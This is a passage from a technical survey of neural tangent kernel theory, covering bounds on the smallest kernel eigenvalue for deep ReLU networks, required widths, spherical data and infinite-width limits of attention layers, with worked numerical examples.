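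Proving stronger results with the same eigenvalue argument raises the exponents again. Golikov's proof that the finite network's predictions stay within $\epsilon$ of the infinitely wide network's throughout training needs a width of order $n^7/(\lambda_0^4\delta^4\epsilon^2)$. This result explains why networks fit true labels faster than random ones, because, as Golikov notes, true labels tend to lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and random labels do not. Song and Yang's guarantee of good performance on new data needs a width of order $n^{14}$, which they present as an improvement. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), which treats one least-squares problem nested inside another, requires a width above $n^{24}(\ln n)^{12}$. When random Gaussian masks multiply the inputs, the proof in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural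 Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) also requires the resulting errors to stay below a threshold proportional to $\delta\lambda_0/n$, so it tolerates less noise when $\lambda_0$ is small.

Extending the proof to deeper networks requires a smaller step size as well as a larger width. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies the same argument to many layers, using a Gram matrix that reduces to the one above when there is a single hidden layer. For fully connected networks, its step size has to be exponentially small in the number of layers.

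## Deep ReLU networks: how the smallest eigenvalue is bounded

The two-layer proof needs only a positive $\lambda_0$, whose size depends on the data. For deeper networks, most authors assumed that the smallest eigenvalue was bounded away from zero. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, replaced this assumption with explicit bounds. Their network has $L$ weight matrices, and so $L-1$ hidden layers of ReLU units. It has no biases, a single output and independent Gaussian initial weights.

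### What they assume about the data, and the ceiling

The $n$ training inputs come independently from one distribution in $d$ dimensions. A typical input has squared length of order $d$, and still does after subtracting the mean. The distribution must also satisfy Lipschitz concentration, which means that any function of the input that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance differs from its average by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-ct^2}$, where the constant $c$ does not depend on $d$. Gaussian inputs satisfy this, as do uniform inputs on a sphere or a hypercube. A distribution split between two large clusters a distance of order $\sqrt d$ apart does not, because an input's position along the line between them does not concentrate around its average.

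The assumption makes different inputs nearly orthogonal. For a fixed $x_j$, the inner product $x_i\cdot x_j$ changes by at most $\|x_j\|\approx\sqrt d$ when $x_i$ moves by one unit. If the data have mean zero, the assumption therefore implies that this inner product is rarely more than a few multiples of $\sqrt d$, while the squared lengths of the inputs are about $d$. Cosines between inputs are of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the near-duplicates that make $\lambda_0$ small almost never occur.

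For such data with mean zero, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the limiting Gram matrix satisfies

$$c\,\mu_r^2\, d\;\le\;\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty)\;\le\; C L d$$

for any fixed even number $r\ge2$. The constants $c$ and $C$ do not depend on depth, and $\mu_r$ is a property of the ReLU function explained below. The probability of success approaches 1 as long as $n$ grows no faster than some power of $d$.

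The upper bound takes one line. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the average eigenvalue, so

$$\lambda_{\min}(K)\le \frac{\mathrm{trace}(K)}{n}.$$

In the limiting kernel, the diagonal entry for $x_i$ is $L\|x_i\|^2$, and these entries average to order $Ld$. In the kernel of the previous section's two-layer network, every diagonal entry is $1/2$, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most $1/2$, with equality when the inputs are orthogonal.

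### From the whole kernel to one matrix

The lower bound starts from a fact about gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to one weight matrix is an outer product $uv^\top$, where $u$ holds the activations entering that layer and $v$ the signal that backpropagation returns to it. The inner product of two outer products factorises:

$$\langle uv^\top,\,u'v'^\top\rangle=(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v').$$

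With $u=(1,0)$, $v=(2,1)$ and $u'=v'=(1,1)$, for example, both sides equal 3. Each layer's contribution to the Gram matrix is therefore the entrywise product, written $\circ$, of two smaller Gram matrices:

$$K=\sum_{l=1}^{L}A_l\circ B_l .$$

$A_l$ holds the inner products of the activations entering layer $l$, and $B_l$ holds those of the backpropagated signals. In the infinite-width limit, $A_1$ is the matrix with entries $x_i\cdot x_j$, and every $B_l$ has ones on its diagonal.

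As before, $\lambda_{\min}(K)\ge\lambda_{\min}(A_l\circ B_l)$ for every layer $l$, so the proof can drop any layer whose term we cannot bound. The resulting bound can be loose. For example, if $P=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $Q=\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, then $P+Q$ has smallest eigenvalue 1, while $P$ and $Q$ each have smallest eigenvalue 0.

A result of Schur from 1911, which holds for any two matrices without negative eigenvalues, removes the $B_l$:

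$$\lambda_{\min}(P\circ Q)\ge\lambda_{\min}(P)\,\min_i Q_{ii}.$$

This holds because subtracting $\lambda_{\min}(P)$ from the diagonal of $P$ leaves a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and the entrywise product of that matrix with $Q$ has none either. For example, if $P$ and $Q$ are $2 \times 2$ matrices with ones on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, their smallest eigenvalues are 0.1 and 0.5. Their entrywise product has off-diagonal entry 0.45, so its smallest eigenvalue is 0.55, larger than both.

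Together these steps give $\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty)\ge\lambda_{\min}(A_l)$ for every layer $l$. For $l=1$ the bound is zero when there are more examples than input dimensions $d$, because the matrix of $x_i\cdot x_j$ has rank at most $d$. The proof therefore uses $A_2$, the Gram matrix of the first hidden layer's activations.

### Why the higher powers carry the bound

The Hermite polynomials $1,\ z,\ (z^2-1)/\sqrt2,\dots$ are orthonormal for a standard Gaussian variable $z$. Let $\mu_r$ be the coefficient of the $r$-th polynomial when ReLU, $\phi$, is written as a sum of them. If $u$ and $v$ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, then

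$$\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]=\sum_{r\ge0}\mu_r^2\rho^r=\frac1{2\pi}+\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\frac{\rho^6}{160\pi}+\dots$$

For inputs of length 1, each entry of $A_2$ is twice this sum, with $\rho=x_i\cdot x_j$. (The coefficients differ from those in the previous section because that matrix involves only whether a unit is active, while this one involves the size of its activation.)

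The constant term gives a matrix of rank 1, and the term in $\rho$ gives one of rank at most $d$. With more than $d+1$ examples, the sum of these two matrices has smallest eigenvalue zero, even though it supplies more than 80% of the diagonal. The matrix of $r$-th powers of $\rho$ is the Gram matrix of all degree-$r$ products of input coordinates, and its rank can be as large as $\binom{d+r-1}{r}$.

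Three unit inputs in the plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, show the change. Their pairwise inner products are $0.5$, $0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Squaring every entry makes all the off-diagonal entries 0.25, and the eigenvalues become 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The squared term alone therefore guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue of the full sum is at least $0.75/(4\pi)\approx0.06$, and the true value is about 0.096.

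For larger matrices the proof uses Gershgorin's theorem, which places every eigenvalue within a distance $\sum_{j\ne i}|M_{ij}|$ of some diagonal entry $M_{ii}$. So

$$\lambda_{\min}(M)\ge\min_i\Big(M_{ii}-\sum_{j\neq i}|M_{ij}|\Big).$$

For the squared matrix above, this gives $1-0.25-0.25=0.5$, a little below the true 0.75.

For 10,000 random unit inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the average of $\rho^2$ is $1/1000$, so the off-diagonal squares in a row add up to about 10, and Gershgorin's bound is negative. The average of $\rho^4$ is about $3\times10^{-6}$, so the off-diagonal fourth powers in a row add up to only about 0.03. The fourth-power matrix therefore has smallest eigenvalue at least about 0.97, and $\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty)$ is at least $2\times0.97/(48\pi)\approx0.013$ at any depth.

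In general, the method needs $n\,|\rho|^r$ to be small. When $|\rho|\approx1/\sqrt d$, this means $d$ must be well above $n^{2/r}$. A larger $r$ allows more examples for a given $d$ but lowers the eigenvalue bound, since $\mu_r^2$ is about 0.080 for $r=2$, 0.0066 for $r=4$ and 0.0020 for $r=6$.

Training can be slow even when the smallest eigenvalue is close to its upper bound. For unit inputs, the constant term gives $A_2$ an eigenvalue of at least $n/\pi$, while $\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty)$ is at most 2 with one hidden layer. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, which governs the number of steps, is therefore at least $n/(2\pi)$, or about 1,600 for 10,000 examples.

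### Finite width: one wide layer is enough

One way to reach finite networks is to show that every entry of $K$ is close to its limit. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the convergence rate they had available would require every layer to have a width of order $n^4$. They get a much smaller width from a matrix Chernoff inequality, which controls the smallest eigenvalue directly. Let $S$ be a sum of independent random $n\times n$ matrices without negative eigenvalues, each of norm at most $R$, and let $\mu$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected sum. One version of the inequality is

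$$P\big(\lambda_{\min}(S)\le\tfrac34\mu\big)\le n\,e^{-0.034\,\mu/R}.$$

In the two-layer network of the previous section, each of the $m$ units contributes a matrix of norm at most $n/m$. For 100 examples, $\lambda_0=0.1$ and a 10% chance of failure, the inequality requires about 200,000 units. The entry-by-entry estimate required $9\times10^8$ because it allowed for all $n^2$ errors combining in the worst way.

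In a deep network, the Gram matrix of one hidden layer's activations is also a sum of one matrix per unit. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so the proof first discards the rare units with very large activations. This can only lower the smallest eigenvalue, and it adds a logarithmic factor to the required width. With high probability, $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is positive if one hidden layer, anywhere in the network, has a width of at least order $n\log^2 n$. The layers after it need only somewhat more than $\log n$ units each. The theorem's probability formula also requires the widths of the layers before it and the input dimension to be at least a small power of $n$, and a larger $r$ makes that power arbitrarily small.

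With He initialisation, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of incoming units, the lower bound on $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is of the same order as the width of the wide layer, and so is the upper bound if no other layer is wider. In experiments on three-layer networks with a first layer of width $8n$, Nguyen and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with $n$, as predicted.

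A wide layer deep in the network is harder to analyse than a wide first layer because ReLU activations are never negative. After one hidden layer, even two orthogonal inputs have a cosine of $1/\pi\approx0.32$. Gershgorin's off-diagonal sum is then about $n\times0.32^r$, which is far too large for big data sets. The proof therefore subtracts the mean activation vector and shows that the resulting vectors have small cosines with one another. The ICML 2021 version contained a mistake in this step, which an August 2022 version corrects without changing the main theorems.

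These theorems describe the network only at its random initialization. They imply that a network of the same depth, with twice as many units per hidden layer, can fit any targets $y$ arbitrarily closely. If $K$ is invertible, some direction $\delta$ satisfies $J\delta=y$, and the difference $[u(\theta+\epsilon\delta)-u(\theta)]/\epsilon$, which the doubled network can compute, approaches $y$ as $\epsilon\to0$. But this does not show that gradient descent finds such weights, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether it converges when a network has a single wide layer in any position.

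### Fewer neurons than examples

The argument above needs a layer of at least $n$ units, because a matrix of activations with fewer columns than rows cannot have full row rank. Parameter counting suggests that about $\sqrt n$ units per layer could be enough, because two adjacent layers of that size have $n$ weights between them. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, prove that this width is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

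Bombari and colleagues avoid Schur's inequality, which keeps only the diagonal of one factor. In the three-input example, the matrix of inner products is singular, so the inequality gives a lower bound of zero on the smallest eigenvalue of its entrywise square, which is actually 0.75. They keep both factors for the weights between the last two hidden layers, and show that $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is at least of the order of the number of those weights.

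Their conditions are stricter in other ways. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and each layer can be wider than the one before it by at most a constant factor. The width limit ties the widths to the input dimension $d$ and keeps $n$ somewhat below $d^2$. The number of weights between the last two hidden layers must also be much larger than $n\log^8 n$. For 100,000 examples, $\log^8 n$ is about $3\times10^8$, so with constants set to 1 these layers would need more than 5 million units each. In the experiments, however, four-layer ReLU networks trained on random data with the Adam optimiser reached zero loss once their widths were of order $\sqrt n$.

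Bombari and colleagues also prove that gradient descent converges, but only from an unusual initialization. They duplicate the last hidden layer with opposite output signs, so that the network initially outputs zero, and multiply the variance of the output weights by $d^3n^2$. For 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the output weights are about $3\times10^8$ times larger than usual, so tiny changes in the hidden weights can fit the data. At the largest step size the theorem allows, each step reduces the loss by a fraction of order $1/n$ if the widths are comparable to $d$.

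### Inputs on a sphere without a distribution

All these results need the input dimension to grow with the number of examples. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, remove this condition along with the assumption about the distribution. They take any unit inputs in at least three dimensions and let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between one input and another or its opposite. For a two-layer ReLU network of sufficient width, they prove that

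$$\Big(1+\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\log d}\Big)^{-3}\delta^2\;\lesssim\;\lambda_{\min}(K)\;\lesssim\;\delta',$$

where $\delta'$ is the distance between the two closest inputs and $\lesssim$ ignores constants. The upper bound agrees with the earlier two-input calculation, where the eigenvalue was proportional to the angle. The lower bound falls as the square of the distance, so for fixed $d$ the true rate remains uncertain.

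Karhadkar and colleagues use spherical harmonics, the analogue of sines and cosines on a sphere, in place of Hermite polynomials and Gershgorin's theorem. For each vector of coefficients $z$, $z^\top K_\infty z$ is the average square of a function on the sphere. They expand that function in spherical harmonics and keep enough high-frequency terms to distinguish inputs a distance $\delta$ apart.

For random inputs on the sphere, the lower and upper bounds become $n^{-4/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples in three dimensions, $\lambda_{\min}$ lies between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, and the lower bound requires a width of order $n^3$ even at initialization. In 101 dimensions, the range is about 0.7 to 0.8. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest eigenvalue does not shrink as $n$ grows if and only if the dimension grows at least in proportion to $\log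 n$.

Their version for deep networks needs a first hidden layer of width about $n/\delta^4$ for fixed $d$, and each later layer can be no wider than the one before it. Its lower bound is of order $\delta^4$ because the proof uses ReLU activations, which change continuously as an input crosses a unit's boundary. The two-layer bound uses the ReLU derivative, which jumps at the boundary and so separates close inputs better.

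*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* extends the two-layer bound to networks with biases. A bias is equivalent to an extra input coordinate equal to 1. Rescaling these longer vectors to unit length puts any data set on a sphere, so the original inputs no longer need equal lengths.

### Depth and noise: results from 2025 and 2026

Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, study how depth affects the limiting kernel when the initial variance keeps the length of activations constant across layers. They cover activation functions of the form $as+b|s|$, which include ReLU, and inputs no two of which are parallel. For unit inputs, the diagonal of the kernel equals the depth $L$ and each off-diagonal entry approaches $L/4$, so $\lambda_{\min}/L$ tends to $3/4$ and, for $n$ inputs, the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue tends to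 $1+n/3$. Extreme depth therefore separates even near-duplicates, but slowly. By their approximation, two inputs one degree apart still have an off-diagonal entry of about half the diagonal after 540 ReLU layers. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value halves the amount by which the off-diagonal entry exceeds $L/4$.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) points out that if the depth stays fixed while the data set grows, the inputs get closer together and the smallest eigenvalue falls towards zero. In a companion paper, Terjék and González-Sánchez prove that the kernel of a finite network concentrates around its limit without requiring the width to grow linearly with $n$.

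Other recent bounds apply to a different architecture or matrix. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) gives a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel derived from networks with shortcut connections, with no hidden dependence on depth. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) bounds the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of an infinitely wide network's outputs, for any activation function with bounded slope. For Gaussian weights, this matrix is, up to scaling, one of the terms in the layer sum, so the bound implies one for $K_\infty$.

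Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, use an eigenvalue bound to prove convergence without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. They add random noise and a penalty on large weights to gradient flow, and choose the penalty so that the distribution of the weights cannot drift too far from the initial one. Any event that is sufficiently unlikely at the start then stays unlikely throughout training. To show that a small $\lambda_{\min}$ is unlikely enough at the start, they sharpen an earlier bound by Banerjee and colleagues for smooth activation functions.

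The expected loss then falls exponentially to a floor that depends on the noise. The theorem covers smooth, bounded activation functions such as tanh and requires a width of order $n^2/\lambda_1^2$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\lambda_1$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the first layer's limiting activation matrix. In the experiments, the Jacobian $J$ moved away from its initial value, so the method does not depend on lazy training.

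## Attention layers at infinite width: which kernel results

Most of the proofs so far compare a finite network's Gram matrix with a fixed limit. A network with attention may have no such limit, because the attention layer passes its information through a matrix of attention weights with one row and one column per token, and this matrix stays the same size however wide the network is.

*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) explains why this makes the usual proofs fail. Every coordinate of the layer's output is an average of values, weighted by the same attention weights. If those weights are still random at infinite width, the coordinates remain dependent on one another, but the standard proofs need them to behave as if they were independent. The attention weights are also complicated functions of the parameters. Each score multiplies a query by a key, so it involves a product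 of two random weight matrices. The softmax then divides each exponentiated score in a row by the sum of them all, so changing one key changes the weight on every token.

### Three tokens and two scalings

Whether the attention weights stay random at infinite width depends on how the query-key product is scaled. Let $m$ be the length of a query or key, and suppose the query and key matrices have independent Gaussian entries, scaled so that each entry of a query or key has mean zero and variance 1. The inner product $q\cdot k$ is then a sum of $m$ terms with mean zero and variance 1, so its typical size is $\sqrt m$. Dividing by $m$ gives a score of order $1/\sqrt m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows, by the law of large numbers. Dividing by $\sqrt m$, as real transformers do, gives a score that tends to a Gaussian with variance 1.

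Take a sequence of three tokens, and a random draw in which the first token's query has inner products of $\sqrt m$, $0$ and $-\sqrt m$ with the three keys. The first token then gives the three tokens these weights:

| $m$ | Inner products | Weights after dividing by $m$ | Weights after dividing by $\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10, 0, −10 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 10,000 | 100, 0, −100 | 0.337, 0.333, 0.330 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
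| 1,000,000 | 1,000, 0, −1,000 | 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |

With the $1/m$ scaling, the softmax becomes a plain average over the tokens as the width grows, while with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the attention weights depend on the random initialization at any width. For example, a draw that gives scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.1 produces weights of 0.391, 0.320 and 0.289.

The difference also affects the Gram matrix. If the three tokens are uncorrelated and a random linear readout turns the first token's output into a single number, the value matrix $W_V$ contributes $\sum_j a_j^2$ to the corresponding diagonal entry of $K$, where $a_j$ are the attention weights. Under $1/m$ scaling, this sum tends to $1/3$. Under $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, it is 0.51 for the draw in the table and 0.34 for the other draw, so $K(0)$ has no fixed limit. A convergence proof for a single head with this scaling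 therefore has to bound $\lambda_{\min}$ for nearly all draws of the scores, rather than for a single limiting matrix.

### What averaging does to the kernel

The $1/m$ scaling gives a fixed kernel, but it also makes the layer's outputs for different tokens of one sequence identical as $m$ grows, because every token receives the same average. If the network produces one output per token, has no residual connections and treats all tokens alike after the attention layer, the Gram matrix of the limiting kernel has identical rows and $\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty)=0$. Even with one output per sequence, averaging can erase word order. If each token's vector is the sum of a word vector and a position vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average. A residual connection adds each token's own vector back, which keeps the tokens distinct.

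The query and key matrices also drop out of the kernel. Dividing the scores by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ shrinks the gradient with respect to these matrices by a factor of about $\sqrt m$, so their contribution to $K$ falls as $1/m$. The formulas of Hron and colleagues agree. Under $1/m$ scaling, the layer's own weights add two copies of the output covariance to the kernel, one from the value matrix and one from the matrix that maps the layer's output back to the network's width. Under $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, with a linear function in place of the softmax, the query and key matrices add two more. In the kernel regime, an infinitely wide layer with $1/m$ scaling therefore weights all positions equally at initialization and throughout training.

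Starting with $W_Q=W_K$ avoids plain averaging while keeping the $1/m$ scaling. Each token's query then equals its key, and the scores converge to suitably scaled inner products of the tokens. In the three-token example, each token has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, so it gives itself a weight of $e/(e+2)\approx0.58$ and each of the others 0.21.

Hron and colleagues prove that fixed attention weights are still too restrictive to reproduce the kernel of a convolution, which gives each neighbouring position its own weight matrix. With fixed weights, the similarity of token $i$ in one input to token $j$ in another has the coefficient $a_i a'_j$. For a convolution over two positions, the coefficients must be $1/2$ for matching positions and 0 for non-matching ones. No fixed weights satisfy this, since $a_1a'_1$ and $a_2a'_2$ cannot both be positive if $a_1a'_2$ is zero. Random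 weights can in principle produce the required pattern on average, for example if both inputs attend entirely to position 1 half of the time and entirely to position 2 the other half. Under $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the kernel contains such averages.

### A kernel limit for "any architecture"

The broadest theorem about limiting kernels uses the $1/m$ scaling. Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, proved that networks of nearly every standard type become Gaussian processes at infinite width, meaning that the random network's outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, proved that their tangent kernels converge to a fixed limit at random initialisation. The theorem covers any combination of fully connected, recurrent, convolutional and graph-convolutional layers with pooling, skip connections, batch normalisation, layer normalisation and attention.

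The method expresses the network's forward and backward passes as a sequence of steps, each of which either multiplies a vector by a weight matrix or its transpose, or applies a function to each coordinate. In a wide network, the coordinates of each vector behave like independent copies of one random variable, so the inner product of two vectors, divided by the width, tends to a fixed number as the width grows. As in the deep ReLU proofs, each weight matrix's contribution to the kernel is a product of two such inner products. If the network uses the same matrix in several places, as attention does for every token, the contribution is a sum of these products over all pairs of places.

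The backward pass reuses the transposes of the forward pass's matrices. Earlier work often treated the transposes as independent of the original matrices, and Yang gives an example where this is wrong. The example is a network with two hidden layers that outputs the average of its squared second-layer activations. At a zero input with a bias of 1, the rescaled gradient at the first layer has mean 2, while the independence assumption gives 0. The assumption gives the right answer if the output weights are random with mean zero, independent of all other weights and not used elsewhere in the network. The theorem assumes this condition or a more general version of it.

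Attention needs one more operation, which averages over the coordinates of some vectors to produce a single number. Yang defines the attention score as $q\cdot k/m$, which is such an average and converges to a fixed value. If the query and key matrices are independent, that value is zero, and attention reduces to a uniform average of its inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a standard transformer with $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, despite the paper's subtitle, "for Any Architecture".

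The extended version of the theorem also assumes "rank stability", which means that vectors that are linearly independent at large finite widths remain independent in the limit. Plain averaging can violate this condition. The attention outputs of the three tokens are linearly independent at finite width, since their attention weights differ slightly, but they are identical in the limit. If the next layer multiplies these outputs by a weight matrix with no residual connection in between, the theorem does not apply, although the limit may still exist. A residual connection typically restores the condition.

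Yang also computed the limiting kernels of a transformer, a recurrent network and a batch-normalised network, and found that they agree with simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192. These results describe networks at random initialisation. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) uses the same framework to study how the kernel behaves during training.

*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) bounds how far a finite network is from its Gaussian limit, and its attention example again uses the $1/m$ scaling. According to the paper, the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling would require a quantitative central limit theorem instead. The paper also assumes that the limiting Gaussian variables are not degenerate, another condition that plain averaging without residual connections can break.

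### Many heads

A transformer layer usually runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices, and combines their outputs. "Width" can therefore mean the length $m$ of the queries and keys or the number $H$ of heads. Under $1/m$ scaling, a large $m$ is enough to make the attention weights deterministic. Under $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, increasing $m$ makes the attention scores Gaussian but leaves them random, and only averaging over many heads removes the randomness.

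Hron and colleagues prove that if $m$, $H$ and the other widths all go to infinity, a network with $1/\sqrt m$ scaling is a Gaussian process. The covariance of the layer's outputs for token $a$ of input $x$ and token $b$ of input $x'$ is

$$\kappa_{ab}(x,x')=\sum_{i,j}\tilde\kappa_{ij}(x,x')\;\mathbb E\big[A_{ai}(x)\,A_{bj}(x')\big],$$

where $\tilde\kappa$ is the covariance of the layer's inputs and $A$ is the random matrix of attention weights. The scores inside $A$ are Gaussian, and the covariance of two scores from the same head is the product of the covariance of their query tokens and the covariance of their key tokens. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) uses the same formula for the scores.

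In the three-token example with $H$ heads, the diagonal entry of $K$ from the value matrices is the average of $\sum_j a_j^2$ over the heads. Its random variation shrinks as $1/\sqrt H$, so it is about 35% as large with 8 heads as with one, and about 10% as large with 96. In simulations by Hron and colleagues with $m=1{,}000$, the output of a single head was clearly not Gaussian, while the output of 100 heads was close to Gaussian.

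The expectation in the formula has no closed form when the weights come from a softmax. Hron and colleagues therefore replace the softmax with ReLU or with the identity function, which leaves the scores as they are. With the identity, the formula becomes

$$\kappa_{ab}(x,x')=\tilde\kappa_{ab}(x,x')\sum_{i,j}\tilde\kappa_{ij}(x,x')^2 ,$$

so attention only multiplies the old covariance by a number that is the same for all pairs of tokens from the two inputs. The tokens exchange no other information in this kernel, and the result is a tractable but rather weak model of attention. In finite networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the replacement did no harm. The softmax version did significantly worse than both alternatives when layer normalisation followed the attention layer.

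They then used the infinite-width kernels to classify images and film reviews directly, without training a network. On CIFAR-10 the kernels came from stacks of convolutional layers with a single attention layer near the end. These were the test accuracies in 2020:

| Layer after the convolutions | Gaussian process kernel | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 65.54% | 66.27% |
| Global average pooling | 77.85% | 77.39% |
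| Local average pooling | 80.36% | 79.71% |
| Attention with softmax, $1/m$ scaling | 80.55% | 79.93% |
| Attention with residual connection | 80.72% | 80.10% |

Attention improved on local average pooling by less than half a percentage point. The best kernel's attention weights also depend only on the distance between pixels, not on the image's content, which makes it similar to local pooling. On the IMDb film reviews, the attention kernel reached 86.09%, against 85.82% for the kernel of a fully connected network applied to averaged word vectors. The best models of the time reached up to 97.4%. These results show that the kernels are usable, but they provide little evidence about the softmax attention of real transformers, because the only kernels that keep the softmax also use the $1/m$ scaling.

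### Few heads

Practical transformers have a limited number of heads. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, cite 8 heads with queries of length 64 in the original transformer and 96 heads with queries of length 128 in GPT-3. They keep the number of heads fixed, use the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling and let the width go to infinity.

In the limit, the scores are Gaussian and independent of the values. Given the scores, each output is Gaussian with a variance that depends on them. In the three-token example with one head, an output has variance 0.51 for the first draw of scores and 0.34 for the second, and other draws can give anything between $1/3$ and 1. Over all draws, the output therefore follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which produces more extreme values than a single Gaussian with the same overall variance. The output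 coordinates also remain dependent, because a draw with a high variance makes all of them likely to be large in magnitude.

To test the theorem, Sakai and colleagues simulated attention on four-token sequences with two heads at widths of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. The distance between the simulated and predicted distributions fell steadily as the width grew. At width 256, their formula matched the simulations with both 1 and 256 heads. The theorem assumes square weight matrices, but the formula also matched when they fixed the query length at 64 and increased the number of heads from 1 to 16 in proportion to the width, as real models do.

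Some researchers argue that the many-heads limit differs significantly from real attention layers. The size of the difference depends on the number of heads, $H$. For independent heads, the excess kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails are, shrinks as $1/H$, so the Gaussian approximation should be much better for 96 heads than for 8.

The theorem describes a single layer's output at random initialization and does not cover gradients, so it does not give a tangent kernel. Sakai and colleagues say that extending it to several layers or to training remains difficult. Convergence proofs for finite networks can avoid this problem by bounding $\lambda_{\min}(K(0))$ directly, and such proofs exist for one attention layer under both scalings.

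## One attention layer at finite width

*On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers* (Wu, Chrysos and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence for a one-layer transformer without taking an infinite-width limit. They bound the smallest singular value of a matrix of activations away from zero at random initialization, then show that gradient descent changes the matrix too little to bring that value to zero.

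### The network and the shortcut

A sequence $X$ of $M$ tokens, each a vector of length $d$, enters a single attention head whose queries, keys and values all have length $m$. This $m$ is the width. The network applies ReLU to each token's output, adds up the results and takes an inner product with a vector of output weights $w_O$:

$$f(X)=s\; w_O\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max\big(0,\;W_V X^\top a_i\big).$$

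Here $a_i$ holds the $M$ attention weights of token $i$. The softmax produces them from scores scaled by $\tau$, which is $1/\sqrt m$ or $1/m$. The paper describes the last step as an average over tokens, but its proofs use the sum. The network outputs one number per sequence and has no residual connection, layer normalisation or separate feed-forward matrix. Gradient descent on the squared loss trains $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $w_O$ together, using all $n$ examples at every step.

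Wu and colleagues compare three initialisations. LeCun initialisation gives the attention matrices variance $1/d$ and the output weights variance $1/m$, with $s=1$. He initialisation doubles both variances. NTK initialisation gives every weight variance 1 and sets $s=1/\sqrt m$.

Let $F$ be the $n\times m$ matrix whose rows are the vectors that $w_O$ multiplies, one row per example. The outputs are $Fw_O$, so the gradient of output $i$ with respect to $w_O$ is row $i$ of $F$, and the output weights contribute $FF^\top$ to the Gram matrix. As in the earlier proofs, the terms from the other weight matrices cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, so

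$$\lambda_{\min}(K)\ \ge\ \lambda_{\min}(FF^\top)=\alpha^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest singular value of $F$. The proof never has to differentiate through the softmax to get its rate. In exchange it needs $m\ge n$ for $FF^\top$ to have full rank.

With LeCun initialisation the shortcut discards little. If the attention weights are nearly uniform, a short calculation shows that the output weights contribute $m/d$ times as much to the diagonal of $K$ as the value matrix does, which is 40 times as much at $m=4{,}000$ and $d=100$. At such widths the network behaves much like a linear model on random features, and attention learns slowly compared with the output weights. With NTK initialisation the two contributions are equal.

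### Two conditions and a rate

Proposition 1 of the paper gives each weight matrix an allowance, the distance it may move from its start. Write $\bar Q$, $\bar K$, $\bar V$ and $\bar O$ for the initial norms of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $w_O$ plus their allowances $c_Q$, $c_K$, $c_V$ and $c_O$. Let $C_x$ bound the typical length of a token, and let $\rho=s\,C_x\sqrt n\,M^{3/2}$. The two conditions are

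$$\alpha^2\ge 8\rho\,\|e(0)\|\max\Big(\frac{\bar V}{c_O},\ \frac{\bar O}{c_V},\ \frac{2\tau C_x^2M\bar K\bar V\bar O}{c_Q},\ \frac{2\tau C_x^2M\bar Q\bar V\bar O}{c_K}\Big),$$

$$\alpha^3\ge 32\rho^2\,\|e(0)\|\;\bar O\,\big(1+4\tau^2C_x^4M^2\bar V^2(\bar Q^2+\bar K^2)\big).$$

If both hold and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, the loss after $k$ steps is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta\alpha^2}{2}\Big)^k L(0).$$

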